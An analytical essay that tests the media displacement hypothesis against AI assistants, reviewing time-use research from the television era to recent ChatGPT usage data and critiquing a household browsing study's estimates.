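# Will AI assistants displace search, forums and professional advice? The media displacement hypothesis as a model

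## The displacement hypothesis and its premises

The displacement hypothesis is the claim from media research that people take the time they give to a new medium from older media. Researchers first applied it to radio and television, and later to the internet. AI assistants, meaning general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, are the newest case. Because the day has a fixed length, someone who starts to spend half an hour a day with an assistant must spend half an hour less on something else. That time may come from conventional search (typing queries into Google or Bing), from reading answers on a forum such as Reddit, or from an appointment with a lawyer. It may equally come from television, sleep, or the time a difficult letter used to take. If the hypothesis is right, search engines and forums should lose the most time, because they do much the same job as assistants.

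### Origins in media research

Concern about how people spend their time is older than broadcasting. McDonald and Dimmick, in their review of a century of leisure research, cite work on time use from as early as 1909. Some early studies reported that films and radio took time away from travelling stage shows, and that films also reduced book reading.

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld examined the relation between radio and reading in *Radio and the Printed Page* (1940). In Britain, *Television and the Child* (1958), by Hilde Himmelweit, A. N. Oppenheim and Pamela Vince, noted that children could make room for viewing by dropping a few activities altogether, trimming everything in proportion, or cutting some things much more than others. The results pointed to uneven cuts. According to *Assessing the displacement effects of the Internet* (Lee and Leung, 2006), television took time from radio,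 the cinema and comics, and the explanation was that all of these had offered children the same thing, an escape.

In 1972 Maxwell McCombs applied this reasoning to money, with the principle that spending on media stays relatively constant, so that in a slow economy one medium grows at the expense of another. In the same year the Hungarian sociologist Alexander Szalai published *The Use of Time*, based on a project that collected records of whole days from people in twelve countries. Szalai was not mainly interested in media, but the project mattered to media research because it gave researchers a way to measure and compare time budgets. A time budget is the total time a person has for a set of activities and how they divide it.

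### The four premises

Applied to AI assistants, the argument has four premises.

1. Total time for media and information is fixed. A person has a time budget for finding things out and for being entertained, and a new medium does not enlarge it.
2. Each hour with the assistant removes an hour from other sources.
3. The loss falls on sources that serve the same need. Media researchers call this property functional equivalence: one source can stand in for the other.
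4. Trust and reliance move with the time. A person who spends less time with a source also gives it less weight when making up their mind. The share of influence that one source has on a particular decision is its reliance weight.

Some notation makes the first three premises easier to tell apart. Let T be the minutes a day a person has for media and information, a the minutes with the assistant, and s₁ to sₙ the minutes with each of the other sources, so T = a + s₁ + … + sₙ. Under premise 1, T stays the same when a rises from zero. Under premise 2, the other sources together lose exactly a minutes. Premise 3 concerns how that loss is divided among them.

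Suppose a person spends 40 minutes on search and forums and 60 on television, and then gives 20 of those 100 minutes to an assistant. If the person cuts both in proportion, search and forums lose 8 minutes and television loses 12. If premise 3 holds in its strict form, search and forums lose all 20. The budget is the same in both cases, so how much search and forums lose depends on premise 3.

Premise 2 follows from premise 1 if the time people spend with an assistant comes out of their media budget, but it may not. A person who has an assistant draft a complaint to a landlord is taking time from letter-writing, which is not media use. An assistant may also displace more time than it takes up. If it settles in two minutes a question that used to take ten minutes of searching, the person has eight minutes to spend on something else, possibly on more searching.

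Premise 4 is an addition, since the early studies measured hours, which cannot show whom a person believes. It is easy to assume because a fall in visits to a source looks like a loss of confidence in it. But it could fail even if the other three premises hold. For instance, people might ask an assistant ten questions a day and still go to a doctor or a newspaper when the answer matters.

Together, the four premises yield fairly definite predictions. Conventional search should lose the most time, since a query and a question to an assistant often serve the same purpose, and the loss should grow roughly in step with the time people spend with assistants. Question forums should lose both readers and people who post questions. The prediction for professionals is less clear, because most people spend only a few hours a year with a doctor or a lawyer, so the daily time budget hardly affects these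 visits. Here the prediction rests on the last two premises, which imply that people should stop going to professionals for information and explanation that an assistant can also give, and that the professional's opinion should count for less in the decisions that follow.

### How researchers test for displacement

A source is a substitute for another if using it lowers use of the other, and a complement if using it raises use of the other. The displacement hypothesis treats a new medium as a substitute for the old ones. A rival view, which Lee and Leung call "user-centric", starts from people's needs. Someone with a strong interest in news will read both news sites and newspapers, because each offers something slightly different, so heavy use of one goes with heavy use of the other (the more-more pattern). On this view, the time for extra news comes out of activities that meet other needs,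 such as sport or the cinema, which is nearly the reverse of premise 3.

Lee and Leung showed that the same survey answers can support either displacement or the more-more pattern, depending on how media time is measured. They surveyed a random sample of households in Hong Kong in late 2002 and obtained 696 interviews, 388 of them with internet users. When they compared minutes, people who spent longer online also watched slightly more television (a correlation of 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation), and their time with newspapers and radio was unrelated to their time online. When they compared shares of each person's total media time instead, the correlation with time online was −0.47 for television, −0.40 for radio and −0.39 for newspapers.

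Lee and Leung prefer the shares because an hour online means something different to a person with ten hours a day for media than to a person with five, and because early internet users may already have had more time for media. This is a fair point, but the shares must add up to 100%, so a larger share for one medium means a smaller combined share for the rest, which guarantees some negative correlation. Dividing by the total also hides whether the total has grown, which is what premise 1 is about. Lee and Leung say it would be better to follow people before and after they take up a new medium, though researchers rarely have the time and money to do so.

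Later research has better instruments. A time diary records everything a person did in a day and for how long. Because the entries must add up to 24 hours, an extra hour spent on one activity has to come out of another, and researchers can look for which one. A clickstream panel is a group of people who consent to have software on their devices record their web visits. Unlike a survey, it doesn't depend on people's memory of what they did online, but it misses phone calls, conversations and any device without the software.

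Neither instrument can by itself separate the effect of an assistant from everything else that changed in the same months. Researchers often do this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. If people who took up an assistant now make ten fewer searches a week than a year ago, and similar people without one make four fewer, the estimated effect is six fewer searches a week. The estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and early adopters of a new tool usually differ from other people.

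### How many people use assistants, and for what

AI assistants have enough users for displacement to show in the figures of other media, if it is happening. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted the consumer version of ChatGPT by July 2025. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and employs several of the researchers, put the figure at 700 million weekly users in its summary of the paper, *How people are using ChatGPT*. The company reported more than 900 million in February 2026. The Chinese news site DoNews, relaying a Bloomberg report, put the number above 1.2 billion by early December, with more than 100 million paying (*ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*).

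The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covered six countries and found that weekly use of generative AI systems had risen from 18% to 34% of people in a year. Weekly use for getting information more than doubled to 24%, becoming the most common purpose, while weekly use for news was 6%. A later survey by the institute, in a different and wider set of countries, found that 10% of people used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% the year before, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

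People's reasons for using AI assistants matter as much to the hypothesis as the number of users, since under premise 3 the purpose determines which source the assistant displaces. Chatterji and colleagues used a language model to sort a sample of ChatGPT messages, so that no person had to read them. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of use. They also sorted messages by intent, classing 49% as "asking", 40% as "doing" and 11% as "expressing". Asking means seeking "information or advice" (OpenAI, 2026) that helps a person to be better informed or to decide better. Doing means having ChatGPT produce something, such as a draft or code.

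OpenAI now publishes these shares regularly in a dataset called Signals. The latest edition, from October 2026, draws on a million messages a month from adults on consumer plans. Rijo (2026) analyzes the files in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* and reports that practical guidance was the largest topic in September 2026, with 28.1% of requests. This category includes how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and questions about health and fitness. Writing had fallen to 21.4%. Seeking information accounted for about one message in five, according to *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026). Guidance and information together made up a little under half of all requests, close to the 49% of the year before, although the two classifications do not match exactly. Some of the guidance is tutoring, which competes more with textbooks and teachers than with Google.

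In the 2025 study, seeking information had grown from 14% to 24% of messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The newer figure of one in five is not evidence of a fall, because OpenAI enlarged its sample in the latest edition and restated the earlier months, so the two series are not comparable, as Rijo (2026) points out in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*. Within the new series, requests related to work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% between July 2024 and September 2026, and asking is the largest category outside work, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Consumer use has therefore moved towards the personal questions that people might otherwise take to a search engine, a forum or an adviser. The dataset leaves out company accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so it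 understates use for work.

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations without relying on OpenAI's own sorting. The conversations came from 65,689 adults on a United States panel whose members shared a year of their chat history. Health was the largest of 28 subjects. It was the main topic of 10.2% of conversations, and people asked a question in four out of five of those. Another 7.8% of conversations involved politics, government or law, and a little over half of those concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. Professional advice is therefore a real part of what people look for in an assistant. However, the panel members volunteered, and people willing to share their chat history may ask different things from people who are not.

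People use different assistants for different purposes. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of the Claude conversations that its maker, Anthropic, sampled in February 2026. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares this figure with ChatGPT's much less technical use. The time a programmer spends on such tasks with an assistant comes mostly from other programming work and perhaps from visits to programming forums, with little taken from newspapers or television.

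A single conversation can also mix purposes. A study of donated ChatGPT histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), contrasts assistants with search engines and online encyclopaedias, where a person enters a query and reads the answer. With an assistant, people describe their own circumstances, ask follow-up questions and hand over a task in one exchange. A tenant may look up the law, complain about the landlord and get a finished letter. To apply premise 3, a researcher has to decide whether that conversation stood in for a search, a friend or a solicitor, and it may have partly stood in for all three.

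Lastly, the usage studies count messages or conversations, while the displacement hypothesis is about time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. This suggests that they spend more time with the assistant, but it does not show how many minutes they spend or which activity those minutes came from. A question that takes ten seconds to type may replace an hour of reading, or it may replace nothing if the person would not otherwise have looked it up.

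## Whether time for media is fixed

Premise 1 holds that people have a fixed amount of time for media and information. The idea is plausible because of the calendar. A week has 168 hours, and as long as each moment counts towards only one activity, a person's activities always add up to 168 hours. Let T now be the hours a week that someone spends on media, assistants included, and R the hours for everything else, such as sleep, work, housework and friends. Then

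T + R = 168

This identity fixes the week but leaves T free to move. Media time can grow by five hours if the rest of the week shrinks by five. Suppose someone starts to use an assistant for a hours a week. If their time with other media falls by m hours and their time for everything else falls by r hours, then

a = m + r

Premise 1 amounts to the claim that r is zero. Settling this requires a record of how people made time for a new medium, and the longest such record concerns television.

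### Where the hours for television came from

Szalai's project collected its diaries in 1965, in both capitalist and socialist countries. Television ownership ranged from 28% in Bulgaria to 95% in the United States. Owners watched for nearly 90 minutes a day, and researchers could compare them with non-owners to see which activities owners spent less time on.

Only about two and a half of those ten hours a week came from other media. Owners spent about 60% less time listening to the radio, 53% less at the cinema and 30% less reading books and magazines. Another two and a half hours came from social life outside the home, including the travel to see people, although owners had somewhat more company at home. About four came from sleep, grooming, gardening, laundry and similar activities. These rounded figures leave roughly an hour unexplained, but m is clearly around a quarter of a, and r is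 most of the rest.

The percentages also imply that non-owners spent between four and eight hours a week on radio, cinema, books and magazines combined. Even if owners had given up those media entirely, they would not have freed enough time for ten hours of television.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because it compares owners with non-owners at a single time. People who bought a set early may already have gone out less or slept less than their neighbours, and in the United States the 5% without one must have been unusual. But the pattern held after researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, and it appeared in almost all 12 countries, so unusual non-owners in one country are unlikely to explain it.

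Some studies in the 1950s avoided this weakness by following people over time, and the long-running "Videotown" research in New Brunswick, New Jersey, found declines in radio listening, filmgoing and light reading, as the displacement hypothesis predicts. But researchers in that period recorded mainly media use, so they had little chance of detecting whether people were also cutting back on sleep or visits to friends.

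Television viewing among Americans aged 18 to 64 kept growing after 1965, from about 10 hours a week in the 1960s to almost 15 in 1975, and colour television seems to have been the main reason. Free time also rose by five hours a week over the decade, so Americans as a whole could watch more without cutting the rest of their leisure. The totals don't prove that the same people gained the free time and spent it on television, but they do show that media time can expand when work and housework shrink, which premise 1 rules out.

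Displacement can also be slow. In 1965 television owners and non-owners spent about the same time on newspapers, but American newspaper reading then fell steadily for decades as TV news became more prominent. A comparison made soon after a new medium arrives can therefore miss later losses, and ChatGPT has only been available since late 2022.

### Shares and minutes in Hong Kong

The television diaries cover all 24 hours, unlike most surveys of internet use. Lee and Leung asked only about media use. They based their argument for displacement on shares of media time, and using shares changed the correlation between internet and television from weakly positive to −0.47. Much or all of that change could arise because shares must add up to 100%.

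Let p₀ be the share of a person's media time that goes to the internet, and p₁ to pₙ the shares of the other media, so that all the shares add up to one. The other shares together equal 1 − p₀. Covariance is a measure of how two quantities vary together across people, and it is negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. The covariance of p₀ with 1 − p₀ is minus the variance of p₀. Since the covariance with a sum is the sum of the covariances,

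Cov(p₀, p₁) + … + Cov(p₀, pₙ) = −Var(p₀)

Because shares of media time add up to 100%, the internet's share must have a negative covariance, on average, with the shares of other media whenever people differ in how much of their media time they spend online. This is true even if time online displaces nothing. If every share had the same variance, the average correlation would be −1/n with n other media, or −0.1 with ten. The correlation with television can be much stronger because television takes up so much of the total. Suppose that the minutes people give to each medium vary independently, so that nobody trades one medium for another, and that the internet takes 30% of media time on average and television 40%. Under a standard model for such data (gamma distributions with a common scale), the correlation between the two shares would still be about −0.53.

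This argument assumes that the total includes internet minutes, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it does. Lee and Leung say they added up time spent on newspapers, television, radio, magazines, the telephone, ICQ (an early instant messenger), e-mail, videos, recorded music, electronic games, books and comics. The internet is not on this list, and they asked about it in a separate question. Yet the worked example in their discussion includes an hour online in the total, and their results give a share for computer use, which is also missing from the list.

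The problem remains if the internet is left out of the total. The shares of the listed media then add up to one, so their covariances with time online must add up to zero, and if some are positive, others must be negative. ICQ and e-mail are ways of using the internet, so their shares naturally rose with time online (correlations of 0.31 and 0.21). At least one other medium on the list therefore had to show a negative correlation, even if nobody watched less television.

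Lee and Leung foresaw part of this objection. They imagine a person who spends an hour each on newspapers, radio and television, then starts spending an hour online and adds an hour to each of the other three. Each old medium's share of total media time falls from a third to two sevenths, although the time spent on it has doubled. They answer that the extra time need not be spread evenly. If the person spends three hours online, three on newspapers and half an hour each on radio and television, the newspapers' share rises to three sevenths. That is correct, but the combined share of the old media still falls from all of the total to four sevenths, and it must fall whenever time online is added.

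They also answer that a jump from three hours to seven is improbable, because the total time people spend on media is roughly constant. This assumes the fixed total that they were supposed to test.

Minutes are not a clean test either, because people with few obligations have time for more of everything. Students and retired people could be heavy users of both television and the internet, producing a positive correlation even if each of them had cut back on television to go online. The survey has more direct evidence, because it asked people how their habits had changed since they went online. It found that 53% said they had cut their television viewing by some or a lot, 40% their radio listening and 35% their newspaper reading. No more than 4% reported an increase for any of the three. These answers depend on memory and cover only media, so they support some displacement but don't show how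 much of the time online came from sleep or work.

### The constancy principle

The constancy that Lee and Leung appeal to is about money. The hypothesis is that consumers and advertisers together spend a constant proportion of a country's wealth on mass media, so a new medium draws no new money from other sectors. McCombs (1972), in *Mass Media in the Marketplace*, took the idea from Charles Scripps, chairman of an American newspaper group. Scripps's company and foundation paid for the research.

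McCombs tested this principle on American figures from 1929 to 1968. Spending on media rose from $6.16 billion to $34.77 billion, but incomes also rose greatly. Media spending drifted downwards as a share of gross national product (a correlation with time of −0.33) and fell a little less as a share of household income. But spending per household in constant dollars showed a slight upward trend after allowing for income growth. Both results could be called "relatively constant", which makes the principle hard to refute.

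Later evidence on the principle of relative constancy is mixed. In Belgium between 1953 and 1991, prices and population predicted consumers' spending on media better than income did. Across more than 70 countries between 1991 and 2001, advertising grew with national income but not in proportion to it, and the principle fitted developed countries better than others. Lacy and Noh (1997) argue in *Theory, Economics, Measurement, and the Principle of Relative Constancy* that the principle's terms are imprecise, its measurements are problematic, and ordinary economic models explain consumer spending better.

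Even if media spending were perfectly constant, it would be weak evidence about how much time people spend on media. A free assistant can take up an hour of someone's evening without using any of their media budget, and a subscription costs the same whether the subscriber uses it for ten minutes a week or ten hours.

### Using two media at once

The 168-hour identity holds only if each moment is counted once. A person who listens to the radio while cooking, or looks at a phone during a film, does two things at once, and researchers have to decide how to record them. If b is the number of hours in which people use media alongside a main activity, a count that includes every medium gives T + b. That sum can exceed 168, and b can grow without any other activity shrinking.

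The Bureau of Labor Statistics' American Time Use Survey codes each activity as a primary activity, so the main diary total comes to 24 hours and background listening largely drops out. The market research firm EMARKETER counts simultaneous media use separately. According to a note accompanying its *Adults Will Spend 16 Minutes per Day With GenAI in 2026* (2026), an hour on the phone in front of the television counts as two hours, one for each. EMARKETER's *AI fuels more desktop use while TV keeps its sports advantage* (2026) uses this method and puts American adults' media time at 13 hours and 26 minutes a day in 2026. If none of those minutes overlapped, eight hours of sleep would leave about two and a half hours for everything else, including work.

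The choice of method affects how fast media time seems to grow. S&P Global's *State of the UK digital entertainment market, 2026* (2026) puts the time that British internet users spend on video, audio and games at nine hours a day in 2025, up from about seven in 2021. These are combined averages, in which music played during a game may well count twice. *From apps to AI search* (2025), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, puts adults' time online at four and a half hours a day, only ten minutes more than a year earlier. UKOM's *Online Market Overview* (2025) gives a similar figure of 4 hours and 37 minutes for December 2025, from software that meters people's phones, tablets and computers and ignores apps running in the background. The Ofcom and UKOM figures leave out much of the television and audio in S&P Global's total, so the levels are not comparable, but someone who wanted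 to show that media time is expanding could choose the figure that best supports that claim.

Japan has a better series, because a research institute of its communications ministry has collected diaries every year since 2012. For the latest report, 総務省情報通信政策研究所's *令和７年度情報通信メディアの利用時間と情報行動に関する調査報告書* (2026), 1,800 people kept diaries for two weekdays and a day off in December 2025, in 15-minute slots, and noted when they were using two media at once. The figures below are average minutes a day for people aged 13 to 69, the group with the longest record. The last row adds up the others, so it counts overlapping minutes twice.

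| Medium | Weekday, 2016 | Weekday, 2025 | Day off, 2016 | Day off, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live television | 168.0 | 125.0 | 225.1 | 157.8 |
| Recorded television | 18.7 | 13.3 | 32.9 | 20.8 |
| Internet | 99.8 | 201.8 | 120.7 | 215.7 |
| Newspapers | 10.3 | 5.2 | 11.9 | 4.8 |
| Radio | 17.2 | 9.9 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| Sum | 314.0 | 355.2 | 398.0 | 405.8 |

On weekdays, internet use grew by 102 minutes while use of the other four media fell by a combined 61, so about two fifths of the growth did not come from time spent on older media. On days off, internet use grew by 95 minutes and use of the others fell by 87, which is close to what a fixed time budget would produce. But the day-off total across all five jumped from 395 minutes in 2019 to 454 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, before falling back.

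Overlap with other activities may explain some of the weekday growth. Between nine and ten in the evening on weekdays, teenagers were also online for 49% of the time they spent watching live television, compared with 46% for people in their forties and 13% for those in their seventies. Some internet time is also work. People of all ages spent 38 minutes a day on e-mail on weekdays and 21 on days off. The Japanese data therefore partly support premise 1 for leisure on days off, but support it much less for the working week, when people can add minutes online at their desks or in front of the television.

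Assistants probably leave less room for overlap than radio or television do. In EMARKETER's *Generative AI is the fastest-growing screen time activity*, analyst Max Willens describes time spent with generative AI as active and engaged, unlike a podcast that plays while someone washes the dishes. A person has to write a question and read the answer, and someone who does this with the television on is hardly watching it.

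### Minutes with AI assistants

The best current figures for time spent with AI assistants are forecasts from EMARKETER (2026), which puts the average American adult at 16 minutes a day in 2026 and active users at 32. That is just under two hours a week for the average adult and a little under four for an active user, or about 1% and 2% of the week. The forecasts count all time with systems built on large language models, on any device, including conversational search. EMARKETER bases such figures on other companies' estimates, trends in device use, company reports, interviews and some research of its own, not on time-use diaries.

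The firm also concludes that AI added new screen time without reducing use of other media. If so, premise 1 is wrong for assistants. But the firm's method counts overlapping minutes twice, so measured AI use can rise without a fall in any other medium, which weakens the conclusion. A second piece of evidence is that Americans' time on desktop and laptop computers has started to rise after a 15-year decline, to 1 hour and 17 minutes a day. The EMARKETER analysts attribute this to AI because the rise began around ChatGPT's launch. The timing fits, but the increase does not show what people gave up for it.

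Other surveys suggest that 16 minutes may be on the high side. The two averages imply that half of American adults are active users. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) found that 24% of adults used chatbots every day in February 2026, including 16% who did so several times a day. If daily users accounted for all the minutes, each would be spending over an hour a day with an assistant. Less frequent users must account for some of the time, but daily users would still need to spend quite a lot. In Japan, *生成ＡＩ利用者の利用実態に関するアンケート結果* (2026), by the secretariat of the government's Consumer Commission (消費者委員会事務局), surveyed 1,442 people who use generative AI. More than 90% reported using it for less than an hour, and just over 20% used it daily. The two countries differ, though, and a minority of very heavy users, such as programmers, could pull up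 the American average.

Some of the time people spend on AI tools does not come out of their media time. IAB UK, a digital advertising trade body, reports in *AI Usage Statistics* (2025) that 44% of British time on AI tools in August 2025 fell between 9am and 5.30pm. Those hours make up about half of the waking day, so use was not concentrated in them, and not everyone online then was at work. Still, many of the minutes must have come from work and study.

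Television owners in 1965 watched for nearly 90 minutes a day, while active users of assistants spend 32 minutes a day on them, a little over a third as much. If a quarter of assistant time came from other media, as it did with television, an active user would spend about eight minutes less a day on other media, and the average adult about four minutes less. Under premise 1, all 16 minutes of the average adult's assistant time would come from other media. A loss of four minutes would be very hard to detect in total media time, since live television in the Japanese diaries fell by 11 minutes on weekdays between 2023 and 2024 alone. It could still be a serious loss for a search engine or a forum if most of it fell there, because people spend far less time on those than on television.

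National time-use surveys cannot yet show which activities lose time to AI assistants. The Japanese diaries divide internet use into activities such as e-mail, social media, video and games, and have no item for AI. The summary of ONS's *Time use in the UK* (2026) covers paid work, unpaid household work, unpaid care, travel and entertainment. France runs its diary survey only about once a decade, and the latest, Insee's *Time Use Survey 2025-2026* (2026), has people record their days in ten-minute lines. Someone who asks an assistant a question for two minutes while cooking will probably write down "cooking".

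The United States is due to start first. In July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) asked for public comment on AI questions to accompany its time diary. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reports that the bureau plans to ask them for two years from January 2027, if the White House budget office approves. The questions cover whether people have used AI tools and for which tasks, and the bureau wants to relate the answers to time spent on work, education, household activities and leisure. This would be the first federal survey to link AI use to a record of the whole day. Researchers could then compare users with non-users across all 24 hours, as they did with television owners in 1965. They would again find it hard to establish cause, because the survey interviews each person about a single day and so cannot show how that person spent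 their time before using an assistant.

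## What happens when an assistant makes a task quicker

Premise 2 is that each hour with an assistant removes an hour from other sources. That was a reasonable guess for television, because watching a programme takes as long as the programme lasts. But an assistant can shorten a task, so it may displace more time from other sources than it takes up.

*Personal Computers, Mass Media, and Use of Time* (Robinson, Barth and Kohut, 1997) compared home computers to "time-enhancing" appliances, which help people get more out of the same hours. In American surveys of the 1990s, computer users were more likely than non-users to use print media, listen to radio news and watch films, and were about as sociable.

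Faster equipment does not always leave people with more free time, though. In Szalai's 1965 diaries, people in Eastern Europe had far fewer cars and household appliances than people in the West, yet they spent about the same time on travel and housework. Westerners seem to have used the faster equipment to go further and wash more clothes. An assistant's effect on people's time also depends on how much more they do once each task is quicker.

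### A worked example

Suppose a household uses its computer for ten hours a week, spending four on tasks, such as looking things up or helping with homework, and six on leisure. It then starts using an assistant that doubles the speed of its tasks, counting time spent typing questions and reading answers. A quarter of its task time now goes to the assistant and the rest to websites, and the household spends any time it saves on leisure on the same computer.

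| Hours a week | Before | Same number of questions | Twice as many questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Websites used for tasks | 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Leisure | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the household asks the same number of questions, its tasks take two hours instead of four. The task websites lose two and a half hours, five times the half hour the household spends with the assistant, and leisure sites gain two hours. If it asks twice as many questions, its tasks take four hours again. The task websites then lose one hour for one hour with the assistant, as premise 2 predicts, but only because the number of questions doubled while the time per question halved.

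More generally, if the assistant makes tasks k times as fast and the household does n times as many of them, its tasks take 4n/k hours. The assistant saves time only while n is smaller than k. If it made tasks twice as fast and the household did three times as many, tasks would take six hours and leisure would shrink to four. Task websites would get four and a half of those six hours, more than before, so the assistant would be a complement to them.

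The total of ten hours is an assumption, and it makes premise 2 look better than it is. Because the total is fixed, task websites and leisure together always lose exactly the time that the assistant takes. A researcher who added up all the other media would find the loss that premise 2 predicts and could miss a large fall in visits to task websites. If the household instead spent its two saved hours in the garden, its computer time would drop to eight hours. Task websites and leisure together would then lose two and a half hours, although the assistant took only half an hour.

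### Household browsing before and after ChatGPT

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on how households divide their time after adopting an assistant. It uses a panel run by Comscore, a company that measures web audiences, which recorded browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Panel members receive incentives such as free programs for taking part. The study excludes computers that people owned for work, and its main estimates compare browsing in 2022 and 2024 for 42,886 households.

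They used a language model to label about 160,000 sites as productive, leisure or mixed, after checking its labels by hand for the 70 most visited sites. Productive sites include search engines, shops, schools and job boards. Google alone accounted for a quarter of productive time in 2021. Leisure sites include Facebook, Twitch and ESPN. YouTube counts as mixed.

Simply comparing adopters with other households would be misleading, because people often take up a new tool when something in their lives changes. Someone who has just lost a job may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job boards, but ChatGPT did not cause the extra time. Economists deal with this by finding an instrument, something that makes adoption more likely and affects the outcome only through adoption. They then use only the differences in adoption that the instrument predicts.

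Blank and colleagues built their instrument from households' web browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They defined a household's exposure as the share of its browsing time spent on sites, such as Wikipedia, the study site Quizlet, Reddit and the job board Indeed, where ChatGPT could help with at least four of the five main activities. They compared households in the same age band, income band and metropolitan area, and controlled for the broad kinds of site each had visited. By late 2024, 20% of the most exposed third had tried ChatGPT, against 12% of the least exposed third.

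For each unit of exposure (on a logarithmic scale), adoption was 1.9 percentage points higher and leisure browsing grew by 2.9 log points more. A log point is a hundredth of a unit of natural logarithm, and small changes in log points are close to percentage changes. If the extra adopters account for the whole difference in leisure browsing, the estimated effect on each adopter is 0.029 divided by 0.019, or about 1.5. That is roughly 150 log points, which means each adopter's leisure browsing was multiplied by about 4.5.

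The table gives the results as multiples of what browsing would have been without ChatGPT. The 95% ranges follow from the t-statistics in the paper. The last column compares adopters with other households of similar age, income and location, without using the instrument.

| Browsing time | Effect of adoption, using the instrument | 95% range | Plain comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 3.5 times | 1.3 to 9.5 | 1.7 times |
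| Leisure | 4.5 times | 1.1 to 18.5 | 1.5 times |
| Productive, including ChatGPT | 1.0 times | 0.4 to 2.8 | 1.7 times |
| Mixed | 0.8 times | 0.2 to 2.6 | 1.5 times |

Leisure's share of browsing rose by about 31 percentage points, and the productive share fell by about 21. Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT let households finish tasks faster and spend the saved time on leisure. Browsing around ChatGPT sessions supports part of this. In the half hours when someone opened ChatGPT, 80% of browsing time went to productive sites and 8% to leisure sites. The productive share was 25 points higher than in similar half hours in households that never used ChatGPT. Among adopters, search sites lost share and gaming sites gained almost ten points. The gaming increase is hard to explain as a direct use of ChatGPT.

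However, the extra leisure time cannot have come from productive sites, because estimated time on those did not fall. Almost all of the growth in leisure browsing added to the total time on these computers. So that total was not fixed, contrary to premise 1, and the extra hours must have come from phones, television, sleep or something else that Comscore's software does not record.

### Inferring a gain in speed from unchanged time

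The browsing data show how long households spent on tasks, but not how much they got done. Blank and colleagues therefore infer the gain in speed from a model of how people divide their time online, which they adapted from research on leisure and video games.

They first use rain to measure how households divide extra browsing time when no new tool has arrived, because rain keeps people at their computers without making any task faster. When rain raised total browsing by 1%, leisure browsing rose by 1.37% and productive browsing by 0.93%. So when people just have more time online, productive time grows about 0.68 times as fast as leisure time.

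After adoption, leisure browsing rose by 151 log points. At the usual ratio, productive browsing should have risen by 0.68 × 151, or about 102 log points, enough to nearly triple it, but it rose by only one. In the model, efficiency explains the remaining 101 log points, because households wanted to get more done and could do so without spending more time.

In symbols, let δ be the gain in speed, so that δ = 1 means tasks take half as long. Let η measure how strongly households respond to faster tasks by doing more of them. If η is 0 and the value of their time does not change, they do the same number of tasks and save all the time. If η is 1, they do twice as many when the speed doubles, and save none. These are the two cases in the worked example. The model gives

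(1 − η) × ln(1 + δ) = 0.68 × 1.512 − 0.011 ≈ 1.01

If η were 1, the left side would be zero whatever the gain in speed, so the gain could not be measured from time data. Finding δ requires knowing η, which is not determined by the browsing data. Blank and colleagues therefore report a "scaled" gain, which turns the right side into a percentage. The exponential of 1.01 is about 2.76, so the scaled gain is 176%. If they assume that ChatGPT also made leisure more efficient, by half as much as tasks, the scaled gain falls to 76%. Their preferred range is 76% to 176%, but other assumptions they consider plausible bring the gain down to 1%.

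They describe this range as an efficiency gain and compare it with workplace experiments in which AI made people roughly 25% to 56% more productive. But the scaled gain is not δ. In the middle of their range of assumptions, η is about 0.84. Dividing 1.01 by 0.16 gives a log gain of about 6.3, which implies that households did their online tasks more than 500 times as fast. The lowest η they consider, about 0.68, still implies a speed about 24 times as fast. Even the 76% at the bottom of the preferred range corresponds to tasks done about 32 times as fast.

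It is not credible that ChatGPT made a household's shopping, banking and homework 24 times as fast in 2024. Blank and colleagues give the example of a leaking tap, where two minutes with ChatGPT might replace half an hour of forums and videos. That would be only 15 times as fast, on a task that suits ChatGPT unusually well. Either the model describes households badly or its input estimates are too large.

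### The size of the leisure estimate

The leisure estimate is probably far too high. The method divides by 0.019, which multiplies any difference between more and less exposed households by about 50. If exposure were associated with just 1% more leisure browsing for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, the estimated effect of adoption would rise by more than 50 log points. For example, a household with a high exposure score in 2021 might have had a teenager studying at home during the pandemic, and its browsing would have changed by 2024 anyway. Blank and colleagues found no significant difference in trends during the year before ChatGPT's release, and the extra leisure appeared mostly in 2024, when adoption picked up. Both findings weaken this objection, but a year is a short time to detect slow changes in a household.

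The estimates are also inconsistent with each other. Based on the shares of the largest sites, productive sites took about 55% of browsing time in 2021, mixed sites 27% and leisure sites at most 19%. If a household with this mix multiplied its leisure time by 4.5 and kept its productive time the same, its total browsing would rise by about 60%, but the separate estimate for total browsing is a rise of 250%. This may be partly because, on a logarithmic scale, a household that goes from one minute of leisure to five counts the same as one that goes from ten hours to fifty, so light users can dominate the average.

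The results for smaller groups are stranger. ChatGPT is estimated to have multiplied leisure browsing by about 93 in low-income households. For middle- and high-income households, the estimates are roughly two times and not statistically significant.

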